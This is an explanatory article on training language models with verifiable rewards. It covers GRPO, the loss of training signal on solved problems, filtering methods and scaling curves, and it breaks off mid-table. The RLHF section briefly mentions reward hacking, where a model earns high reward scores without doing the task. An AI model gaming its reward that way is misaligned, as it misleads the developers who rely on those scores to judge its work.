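# Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards on curated reasoning problems, and the limits to scaling it

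## What is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and why is it said to scale badly?

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the right ones more likely. Developers have used RLVR mainly on mathematics and programming, where it has produced much of the recent improvement. But it depends on a supply of suitable problems, and some researchers argue that this supply will limit how far the method can scale.

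### From predicting text to reasoning in steps

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The model writes by drawing a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

The probabilities come from pretraining. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and, at each position, adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning models on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

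A pretrained model continues text, so it may not answer questions well. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller, more specific dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, this dataset contains example questions with good replies, and the model learns to predict the replies token by token. In discussions of RLVR, "base model" means the model before RLVR is applied, whether or not it has already been fine-tuned.

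In this field, reasoning means writing out intermediate steps, usually called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. These steps help because the model predicts each token from the text so far, including what it has already written, so later steps can use earlier results. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. With only a few worked examples in its prompt, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit additions right. After repeated training on its own sums, written out digit by digit with the carries, it got 89.5% right on sums of up to five digits. A version trained to state the answer directly got 76.3% right.

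### One cycle of training

In a simple example problem, a teacher buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and hands out 59 pencils, and the question is how many remain. The training set contains this question and the answer, 25, but no worked solution.

The model begins by producing, say, eight rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt at the problem, including the reasoning and the final answer. The eight differ because the model samples its tokens at random. One multiplies 7 by 12 to get 84, subtracts 59 and answers 25. Another also gets 84 but subtracts wrongly and answers 35. A third multiplies wrongly to get 82, then subtracts wrongly too and gets 25 by luck.

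A program called a verifier then scores the rollouts. Here the program is very short. It finds the number the model put in an agreed place, such as a box at the end, and compares it with 25. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The lucky rollout gets the same reward as the sound one because the program checks only the final answer. If three of the eight rollouts match, the model's pass rate on this problem is 37.5%.

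The training algorithm then changes the parameters so that the tokens in the three successful rollouts become a little more probable and the tokens in the five failures a little less so. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used, the size of the change depends on how each rollout scored against the others on the same problem. Many recipes add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from an earlier copy of itself. A single update does very little, but the cycle repeats with the updated model and other problems, and over thousands of rounds the slips become rarer.

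DeepSeek ran this cycle on a large scale to train a model called R1-Zero. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 rollouts apiece, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The rollouts also grew longer during training, and the model increasingly went back over its earlier steps and tried other approaches, although it had no worked solutions to copy. The paper notes that the pretraining text contained a good deal of mathematics and code, so the base model could already produce plausible attempts for the reinforcement learning to select from.

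### Imitation and human preference

Supervised fine-tuning could also teach a model to solve the pencil problem, but somebody would have to write out the solution. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) explains that supervised fine-tuning uses triples of question, reasoning and answer, with human experts typically writing the reasoning, while RLVR uses only the question and the answer. RLVR therefore saves a great deal of expert time. *DeepSeek-R1* also argues that human solutions can hold a model back, because people tend to leave out the checking and second thoughts that would be useful to learn from.

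With imitation, a model can learn from a worked solution even when the problem is far too hard for it to solve, whereas RLVR has nothing to reinforce until at least one rollout succeeds.

The other established method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies and say which they prefer, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those preferences, and its score serves as the reward. This suits qualities such as helpfulness, for which no answer key exists. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Pre-Training* that the preference data are costly and that a learned reward model is open to reward hacking, in which the model being trained earns high scores without doing the task as intended. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of its reasoning training for the same reason. There is some direct evidence that they add little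 where an answer key exists. When Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) combined a reward model's scores with the verifier's on grade-school mathematics in *Tülu 3*, the results were noisier and worse than with the verifier alone.

### Where the method came from

The basic training loop predates the term "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards". In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues started with about ten worked examples and had GPT-J write reasoning for a large set of questions. They discarded the reasoning that led to wrong answers, fine-tuned the model only on the rest, and repeated the process. They presented this "self-taught reasoner" as an approximation to reinforcement learning.

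The approach became widely known in September 2024, when OpenAI announced its model o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought. Accuracy rose as OpenAI used more computing power for training and as the model worked longer on each question. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of problems on a single attempt, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI did not disclose the training problems or how it scored the attempts in the announcement, so it is unclear from that source how closely o1's training followed the cycle above.

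Lambert and colleagues introduced the name two months later with Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They replaced the reward model in the existing RLHF objective with a verification function, and called the method a simplified form of earlier bootstrapping work. Their training set was small, with just under 30,000 prompts. About half of these were unrelated to mathematics and asked for replies that met exact constraints on their form, each of which a short program could test. During the RLVR stage, the largest Tülu model, with 405 billion parameters, improved from 59.9% to 67.3% on a standard set of competition problems.

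DeepSeek then published its recipe in January 2025. R1-Zero showed what the method could do without prior fine-tuning, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek trained R1, the version meant for users, by alternating reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, and added preference rewards for general conversation.

### What a training item must contain

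Every training item needs a problem and a way to check the answer automatically. Mathematics problems usually come with a reference answer, multiple-choice questions with the correct option, and programming tasks with a set of tests that the model's code must pass. The reasoning data in *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, include about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles.

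A way to check answers is often harder to obtain than the questions themselves. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) mentions a collection of 1.66 million machine-written programming questions, of which only 380,000 ended up with usable tests. The rest may be good questions, but RLVR cannot use them without such tests.

RLVR also leaves out whole kinds of work for the same reason. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct. (A computer can check each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but a person or program must first translate the problem into that language.) Lu and colleagues add medical diagnosis, and textbook questions in subjects like economics that need several paragraphs of explanation. Good answers to these can be worded in many ways. A rule can establish that 0.5 and 1/2 are the same number,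 but according to *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026), such rules are of limited use when valid answers are free-form and vary on the surface. Creative writing is harder still, because there may be no reference answer to compare with. *RLPR* (2025) attributes the concentration of RLVR research on mathematics and code to this dependence on domain-specific verifiers.

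Slow verification can also limit training. Software engineering tasks can be checked with tests, but DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on them for R1 because the long evaluations slowed the whole training process.

### The argument that it scales badly

Pretraining scaled by training models on more text, and almost any text was usable. DeepSeek's base model learned from trillions of tokens, while about 80,000 reasoning problems are listed for its reinforcement learning. Tokens and problems are different units, and one problem can yield many long rollouts, but the contrast explains why RLVR is said to scale badly. Dong and colleagues write that RLVR is "constrained by the scarcity of annotated data with verifiable answers", and that this limits it to fine-tuning in particular domains.

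The argument rests on three claims: models stop learning from a fixed set of problems, new hard problems are expensive to make, and training on a narrow range of tasks improves performance only within a narrow range. Each claim could be true without the others. If models stopped learning from old problems but new ones were cheap, for instance, a developer would keep making more. Several of the clearest statements of these claims come from papers that go on to propose a remedy, and researchers proposing a remedy have some reason to describe the shortage in strong terms.

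A fixed set of problems becomes less useful for training as the model improves. Once all eight rollouts on the pencil problem answer 25, they earn the same reward, and the algorithm has no better or worse attempt to tell apart. An olympiad problem on which all eight fail is equally useless for now. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues found that their loop stopped improving once the model could solve no new training problems, so they showed the model the answer and had it write reasoning that led there. *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that as models grow stronger, scaling RLVR "increasingly becomes a data problem", because training needs a continual supply of problems at the right level. On this account, using more computing power on the old set brings steady gains at first and then less and less.

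Replacement problems are said to be expensive because they must be hard enough for the improved model to fail sometimes, yet still have correct answers or tests. Writing them therefore takes more expertise as models get better. *Golden Goose* describes the collection of human-written problems as "expensive, difficult to scale, and limited to narrow domains", and reports finding no open RLVR data at all for cybersecurity. In finance, Lu and colleagues started with 340 expert-curated questions. They write that even in mathematics, good human problems are becoming harder to find as the internet's supply runs out. Programs can generate unlimited problems, but people have to design each generator by hand, and its output often changes the surface details while the reasoning stays the same.

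The remaining claim is that narrow training gives narrow gains. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), a post on the blog of the writers' company, Mechanize, puts it most bluntly. It compares current practice to the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when developers fine-tuned a separate model for each task, and argues that training on narrow tasks in specialised settings produces capabilities that "generalize poorly" and deteriorate quickly in situations the model has not met. Some results reported by developers are consistent with this. Lambert and colleagues found that RLVR raised scores on the skills it targeted but did not guarantee a higher average across all their tests. Human judges favoured OpenAI's o1-preview over GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics and coding, but did not prefer it on some natural-language tasks. If the claim holds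 generally, a large stock of mathematics problems will do little for a model's work in law or medicine, and a developer who wants progress there will have to pay for new problems in each subject, where checkable answers are scarcer.

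## Why does a fixed set of problems stop producing a training signal?

A problem gives GRPO no training signal when all its rollouts earn the same reward. A short calculation gives the probability of this and shows why it rises as the model improves.

### The advantage formula

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a baseline, meaning an estimate of the reward the model can expect on a problem, so that it can favour the attempts that did better than expected. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network to supply this estimate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, replaced that network with the average reward of a group of rollouts on the same problem, which saves a good deal of computing. A rollout's score relative to its group is its advantage:

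advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight rollouts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, so training strongly raises the probability of tokens in the two correct rollouts and weakly lowers the probability of tokens in the six wrong ones. If seven of the eight rollouts were correct, the one wrong rollout would have an advantage of −2.65 and each correct one +0.38.

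If all eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 1 and every reward minus the mean is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so programs usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and every advantage is then 0. The advantages are also 0 if all eight rollouts fail. In both cases, the developer has spent compute on eight rollouts whose rewards provide no training signal.

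If training includes a penalty for drift, that penalty still affects the updates when the advantages vanish. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated this effect with 190 competition problems that the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. When training used only these problems, the advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the updates, which held the model in place instead of improving it.

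Mixed groups also differ in how much training signal they provide. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update on a problem equals the contrast between its correct and incorrect rollouts multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The proof covers the first update after sampling and leaves out the drift penalty. For eight rollouts, the multiplier is 0.50 when four are correct, 0.33 when one or seven are, and 0 when none or all are. A group with a single failure still gets about two-thirds of the largest multiplier, so as a problem gets easier, the signal shrinks mostly because mixed groups become rare.

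### The chance of a mixed group

Let p be the model's pass rate on a problem and G the number of rollouts in a group. If the rollouts are independent, all of them are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The group is therefore mixed with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Pass rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
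| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.999 or 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

With 16 rollouts per visit, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time gives a signal on about four visits out of five. At a pass rate of 99%, it gives a signal on about one visit in seven. At 0.1%, it takes on average about 63 visits, or 1,000 rollouts, to get one group with both successes and failures. Larger groups help, but they need proportionally more compute, and no group size helps at a pass rate of exactly 0% or 100%. Whether a problem is effective, meaning that the current model both succeeds and fails on it, therefore depends on the model and, in practice, the rollout budget.

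Real collections contain many problems that a model almost always or almost never solves. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with 64 recorded attempts at each by Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated that 44% of the problems would give a uniform group at G = 8, 32% at G = 16 and 17% at G = 64. The model had solved 7.2% of the problems on every attempt and 4.0% on none. Bay and Yearick treat these 11.2% as giving a uniform group at any size, which is a little too strong, since a model that fails a problem 64 times might still solve it on the thousandth attempt.

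### How training uses problems up

Each useful update raises the pass rate on the problem that produced it, so successful training moves problems from the top row of the table towards the bottom. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the share of problems on which every rollout was correct kept rising throughout training. As that share rises, fewer problems in each batch contribute to the update, which makes it weaker and noisier.

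*EP-GRPO* (2026) measured the waste in a GRPO run on MATH, a widely used set of competition problems, with eight rollouts per group. Groups with identical rewards, which give no training signal, appeared in 53.6% of steps in the early stage and 61.8% in the late stage, and used more than 46 million tokens. Most of the waste was there from the beginning. The loss can be much greater in a more heavily trained model. For one such model, only about a quarter of 136,000 problems were still effective.

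Whether uniform groups are mostly all wrong or all correct depends on the model. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) measured the first 200 training steps for three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, passed every rollout in about 5% of groups and failed every rollout in 61%, so it wasted most of its rollouts on problems it could not solve. The larger models had more mixed groups, 44% to 49%, and more of their uniform groups were all correct, so more of their wasted rollouts went to problems they had already mastered.

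Pass rates on the hardest problems tend to stay near zero because the model has no success to reinforce. But the model uses the same parameters for all problems, so practice on easier ones can improve it until an occasional rollout solves a hard one. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, each of 6,000 problems had its own adjustable pass rate, with starting values from Big-Math, so learning on one problem could not help with another. The share of uniform groups climbed towards 100% over 150 steps. Because it leaves out transfer between problems, the simulation shows how the training signal runs out more reliably than how quickly this would happen in a real model.

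### Filtering, resampling and retirement

The simplest response is to drop uniform groups before the update. This avoids computing an update that would have done nothing, but the developer has already used compute to generate the rollouts, and the batch shrinks. In the measurements on the smallest Qwen3 model, an average of 692 out of 2,048 rollouts remained.

Yu and colleagues use a method called dynamic sampling to refill the batch. They draw problems and generate rollouts, discard any problem whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong, and continue until the batch is full of problems with mixed results. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 17,000 mathematics problems with 16 rollouts each. Dynamic sampling raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%. It was the last of five changes added in sequence, so the eight-point gain is its effect with the other four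 already in place.

Yu and colleagues found that the extra rollouts hardly changed total training time, because their machines already spent much of each step waiting for the longest rollouts and the model needed fewer steps. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) argues, however, that the discarded groups still require full rollouts, which take a lot of compute. The compute needed also grows as more problems stop producing a signal. If a third of groups are uniform, filling a batch takes one and a half times as many groups; if nine-tenths are, it takes ten times as many.

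*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) tested dynamic sampling with eight rollouts per group and found that it used more compute without improving accuracy. The paper's explanation is that the filter can remove the correct rollouts for a problem and leave only the inferior ones. Yu and colleagues' rule drops whole groups, so the two implementations may have differed, and the result is weak evidence against Yu and colleagues' method.

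A developer can save rollouts by dropping problems before sampling answers to them. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* describes one version, in which the developer periodically pauses training, tests the current model on the whole set and removes the problems that are trivial or too hard for it. The model keeps changing between these tests, so the difficulty estimates go out of date. The paper's own method trains a predictor to estimate the pass rate on each candidate problem during training, and generates rollouts only for problems with intermediate estimates.

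These methods concentrate training on the problems that still produce a signal, but they cannot add new ones. If a model has mastered 9,000 of 10,000 problems, a perfect filter fills every batch from the other 1,000, so the model sees each of those ten times as often. Training becomes faster, but the remaining problems also stop producing a signal sooner.

Filtering can also discard hard problems that would give a training signal with more rollouts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that with the same group size for every problem, a low pass rate almost guarantees a uniform group, so DAPO shifts towards problems of medium difficulty. The paper proposes giving difficult problems more rollouts. Bay and Yearick calculate that capturing 95% of the signal from an unlimited group takes 11 rollouts on a problem with a 50% pass rate and 69 on one with a 5% pass rate. Extra rollouts recover problems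 that the model solves occasionally, but not those it never solves.

### Getting more out of solved problems

A model may still sometimes fail a problem that it solved in every rollout during screening. With a 90% pass rate, for example, it gets eight out of eight rollouts right 43% of the time. Several papers from 2026 try to use the remaining failures or to find differences among the successes.

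*Too Correct to Learn* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces Mixed-CUTS, a method that makes the model take less likely routes in half of the 16 rollouts for each problem. In those rollouts, it takes the five most probable next tokens, removes any with a probability below 3%, and picks uniformly at random from the rest. Some of these rollouts fail on problems that the model would normally get right, so the group contains both correct and incorrect answers.

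They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on MATH. For training, they switched off its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on a single attempt. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA test knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, including law and biology.

| Qwen3-4B | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
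|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.5 | 24.2 | 21.5 | 63.8 | 33.1 |
| Plain GRPO on MATH | 86.4 | 32.5 | 26.6 | 68.6 | 40.0 |
| Mixed-CUTS on MATH | 90.8 | 46.0 | 41.7 | 69.7 | 41.3 |
| Before training, thinking mode on | 89.9 | 54.1 | 42.1 | – | – |
| Plain GRPO on DAPO's harder problems | 92.6 | 65.6 | 54.1 | – | – |

Mixed-CUTS scored 15 points higher than plain GRPO on the 2025 AIME, which is a large gain, but the same model had already scored 42.1% with thinking mode on. Rollouts averaged around 1,200 tokens under plain GRPO and peaked at more than 1,800 under Mixed-CUTS, so part of the gain may come from restoring long reasoning the model could already do. Outside mathematics, Mixed-CUTS beat plain GRPO by little more than a point. MATH was also far from exhausted for this model, which failed more than one in six test questions before training.

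Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, ran a stricter test. They kept only about 4,300 MATH problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts, and averaged the results over eight benchmarks. On Qwen3-4B, Mixed-CUTS scored 36.8, compared with 38.7 for plain GRPO and 35.8 for the untrained model. It beat GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B, but on Llama-3.1-8B it scored 17.4, compared with 25.0 for GRPO and 23.0 for the untrained model. This is not an exact replication, because Yang and colleagues used groups of 8 where Liang and colleagues used 16, but it makes the earlier gain look fragile.

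Their own method asks the model to write wrong solutions on purpose and includes two of them in each group of eight. The average score rose to 41.2 on Qwen3-4B and from 25.0 to 25.6 on the Llama model. Most of the gain on Qwen3-4B came from instruction following and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which plain GRPO had made the model worse. On the 2025 AIME, the method scored slightly below plain GRPO.

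Restoring a non-zero advantage is not enough to produce a useful training signal. Yang and colleagues added imaginary rollouts with a reward of 0 to each all-correct group, which gives every real rollout a positive advantage. On Qwen3-4B, every version of this method did worse than plain GRPO. Changing a correct rollout's final answer to a wrong one while keeping its sound reasoning also did worse. A useful failure apparently has to contain a reasoning mistake that the model can learn to avoid.

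In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) take such mistakes from the model's own rare failures. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained to reason, 128 attempts at each of 7,500 MATH problems. It failed between one and seven times on 2,147 of them. For each of these, they took one failed rollout, cut it partway and had the model continue from the faulty beginning. They chose the cut so that about half of the continuations would reach the right answer, which turns a nearly solved problem into one of medium difficulty.

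Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary training on the same 2,147 problems reached only 40.7%, so nearly all of the gain came from the faulty beginnings. Ordinary training on 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty reached 44.0%, or 44.4% when Kim and colleagues allowed longer rollouts. For this model, the method therefore improved accuracy about as much as replacing every old problem with a new one.

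The trained model recovered better from a wrong start but benefited less from a correct one. The full procedure used more than 5 billion tokens to find the failures and choose the cuts, although Kim and colleagues estimate that simpler sampling would reduce this to about 0.75 billion. Adding the unsolved and partly solved MATH problems to the training mix lowered the average to 42.3%, and the researchers could not establish why. The method could not use another 2,455 problems, a third of the set, because they produced no failure in 128 attempts.

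*Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) uses only correct solutions. It ranks them by quality and trains the model to prefer the better ones, using methods built for preference data instead of GRPO. The ranking is based on either the model's own judgement or its entropy, a measure of how uncertain it was about each token, with lower entropy counted as higher quality. On long sums, the entropy ranking raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 10.6% to 29.3%. Imitating correct solutions had already brought it to 19.4%.

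The approach helped less on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The entropy ranking raised accuracy from 67.8% to at most 71.2%, and one method that relied on the model's own judgement lowered it to 55.4%. Using a much larger model as the judge raised accuracy to 75.5%, but a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to use. When Hiss and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned version, which had already received the kind of training commercial models get, accuracy began at 84.3% and no ranking of correct solutions raised it by more than 0.1 points. Ordinary fine-tuning might therefore have produced much of the earlier gain.

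Solved problems therefore retain some value, but the evidence suggests that it runs out quickly. All of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters. When Kim and colleagues repeated their procedure on the improved model with newly collected failures, accuracy rose by 0.5 points, compared with 3.9 the first time. Liang and colleagues gained far more from harder problems than from a better way of using easy ones. Qwen3-4B scored 54.1% on the 2025 AIME after training with plain GRPO on DAPO's 17,000 problems, more than 12 points higher than after training with Mixed-CUTS on MATH. Using Mixed-CUTS on the harder DAPO set added only another 1.9 points.

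## How much does more training on the same problems achieve?

A model can keep improving for a long time on problems it has already seen, but each extra hour of training eventually adds very little. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured this using more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour, and built a training recipe called ScaleRL from the results.

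Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of these at random and trained on the other 52,000 or so. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each held-back problem 16 times, and they recorded the average pass rate. Memorising training answers could not raise this score, which measures performance on unfamiliar problems of the same kind. More compute in these runs meant more passes through the same 52,000 problems.

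### The ScaleRL curve

Khatri and colleagues found that the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

R = R0 + (A − R0) ÷ (1 + (Cmid ÷ C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, and R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as training continues. Cmid is the compute at which the pass rate is halfway from R0 to A. B sets the steepness of the curve, so with a larger B, more of the gain comes close to Cmid and the pass rate then levels off sooner.

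To illustrate with invented values, let R0 = 0.30, A = 0.61, B = 2 and Cmid = 2,000 GPU-hours. At 2,000 GPU-hours, Cmid ÷ C is 1, so the model has made half of its possible gain of 0.31 and R is 0.455. At 8,000 GPU-hours, Cmid ÷ C is 1/4 and its square is 1/16, so R is 0.30 + 0.31 ÷ 1.0625, or 0.592. At 100,000 GPU-hours, R is 0.610. Going from 2,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours therefore adds almost 14 percentage points, and going from 8,000 to 100,000 adds less than 2 more.

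The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours and took 7,400 steps, about 3.5 times as many as ProRL, an earlier long run on a smaller model. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, which gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the second half of the run followed the prediction closely. Their fitted values for this setting imply that the model had made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by the end, so the second half of the compute produced about a twentieth of the gain.

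These ceilings are estimates. In three identical runs, the fitted value varied by up to 0.015 either way, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds that a fitted ceiling is unreliable unless the run is long enough to level off. The largest ScaleRL run was long enough, but many of the early comparisons between design choices lasted only about 4,000 GPU-hours, so their ceilings depend much more on extrapolation.

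### What raised the ceiling

The table gives the fitted values for four of the larger settings. The standard setting allows about 14,000 tokens per rollout. Llama-4 Scout is a larger model that uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token.

| Setting | Ceiling A | Steepness B | Midpoint Cmid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 8B model | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
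| Larger batch | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Longer rollouts and larger batches both raised the ceiling, but they also more than quadrupled the compute needed to reach the midpoint. A developer who compared the settings after 3,000 GPU-hours would have picked one with a lower ceiling.

Some technical choices also had a large effect on the fitted ceiling. Starting from a more basic recipe, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer. Replacing DAPO's loss function with either of two newer ones also raised it substantially. Other choices, such as how to normalise the advantages, mainly affected how quickly the model improved.

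Khatri and colleagues tested two ways of filtering problems. One excluded from the update any group of answers that all received the same reward, and the other permanently removed a problem once the model's pass rate on it reached 90%. Both raised the performance ceiling when they were added during development. But when the researchers reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, the ceilings stayed within the margin of error and the choices mainly affected training speed. Filtering therefore seems to help a sound recipe reach roughly the same level sooner.

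All of the mathematics runs used the same problem set, and Khatri and colleagues label their equation "fixed model and training data". The ceiling of 0.645 is for one model trained on that set with one recipe, so we can't tell from it whether another 52,000 problems would have taken the model further. There was also more to learn from the existing problems, because Scout, the larger model, reached a higher ceiling on the same set and overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the smaller model's compute.

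The curve may also overstate the benefit of long training, because it covers only problems like those in the training set. In runs with smaller batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped rising early, while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising.

### How often the model saw each problem

The number of passes in the largest run depends on its batch size, which Khatri and colleagues describe inconsistently. Their main text gives it as 2,048 prompts, meaning problems, but their appendix suggests 2,048 completions. The appendix counts the standard batch of 768 in completions (48 problems with 16 rollouts each) and lists 2,048 in the same series as 512 and 768. Elsewhere, the paper describes its larger batches as 2.5 times the standard size, which roughly fits 2,048 completions, whereas 2,048 problems would be 43 times the standard number.

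On this reading, each step used 128 problems. Over 7,400 steps, that makes about 947,000 visits to 52,000 problems, or an average of 18 visits and 290 rollouts per problem. ScaleRL stops using problems that the model has nearly mastered, so it must have visited the harder ones more often.

### New problems or repeated ones?

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested repetition directly. They used GRPO and a collection of more than 50,000 mathematics problems to train the Qwen2.5 family, which ranges from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their measure is the error rate L on 500 held-back problems, which is 1 minus the pass rate. They found that it fell with compute according to a power law:

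log L = −k × log C + E

E is a constant for each model, and k measures how efficiently the model learns. Ten times as much compute multiplies the error rate by 10^(−k). Larger models have a higher k, but the advantage levels off, which Tan and colleagues describe with k = Kmax ÷ (1 + N0 ÷ N), where N is the number of parameters. One of their fits for the base models has Kmax = 0.135 and N0 = 13.1 billion. This gives k = 0.047 for the 7B model and 0.114 for the 72B model, so ten times as much compute cuts the error rate by about 10% for the 7B model and 23% for the 72B model. A 72B model that failed half of the problems would fail about 38% of them after training with ten times as much compute. The same formula fitted Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, with a lower Kmax.

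A power law of this form has no ceiling short of a perfect score, which seems to contradict the ScaleRL curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers an explanation based on a simplified mathematical model of training on one problem, in which both kinds of curve are close approximations over a limited range of compute. A good power-law fit to a short run is therefore weak evidence that improvement will continue. Khatri and colleagues found that a power law fitted to their largest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%, but the run levelled off near 65%.

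Tan and colleagues tested repetition by varying the number of different problems while keeping the total number of problem visits constant, so a model trained on fewer problems saw each one more often. The samples all had the same mix of difficulty. Performance did not drop significantly when the model saw each problem up to 25 times. At 100 times, the model showed clear signs of overfitting, meaning that it had adapted to the particular training problems at the expense of new ones.

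Repetition helps less in pretraining than in RLVR. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) cites evidence that the returns from repeating ordinary training text diminish after about four passes, and *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that each further pass does more damage than the last. A likely reason is that pretraining shows the model the same tokens each time. In RLVR, the model writes new rollouts each time it sees a problem, so it learns from new text, including mistakes it did not make before.

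The gains in Tan and colleagues' runs were mostly in mathematics. Training raised scores on four external mathematics tests, from grade-school word problems to the AIME. Scores on coding and on graduate-level questions from many subjects barely changed, and some larger models became worse at logic puzzles. More passes through the same problems would have done little to improve performance in those other areas.

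### How small can the set be?

If models tolerate repetition, a small set of problems might be enough, as long as they are the right ones. In *LIMR*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,523 problems from MATH and recorded the average reward on each problem in every pass. They then scored each problem by how closely its rewards followed the average for the whole set. A problem that the model solved every time from the start scores 0, and one that it never solved also scores poorly once the average is above one-half. The method therefore favours problems that the model learned during the run.

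A fresh copy of the model, trained on only the 1,389 problems that scored above 0.6, averaged 58.1% on three mathematics tests, compared with 57.0% for the full set and 49.4% for a random selection of the same size. Many of the problems were therefore redundant for this model, since a sixth of them were enough to match the full set. But finding that sixth required a training run on the full set, so the result does little to reduce the cost of collecting problems.

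The selection method also does less well in another study. *Towards High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of choosing 20% of a training set, using the same total number of rollouts as for the full set. The table shows average scores on five tests, which include science and coding.

| Starting model | Untrained | Random 20% | LIMR's method, 20% | Tang and colleagues' method, 20% | Full set |
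|---|---|---|---|---|---|
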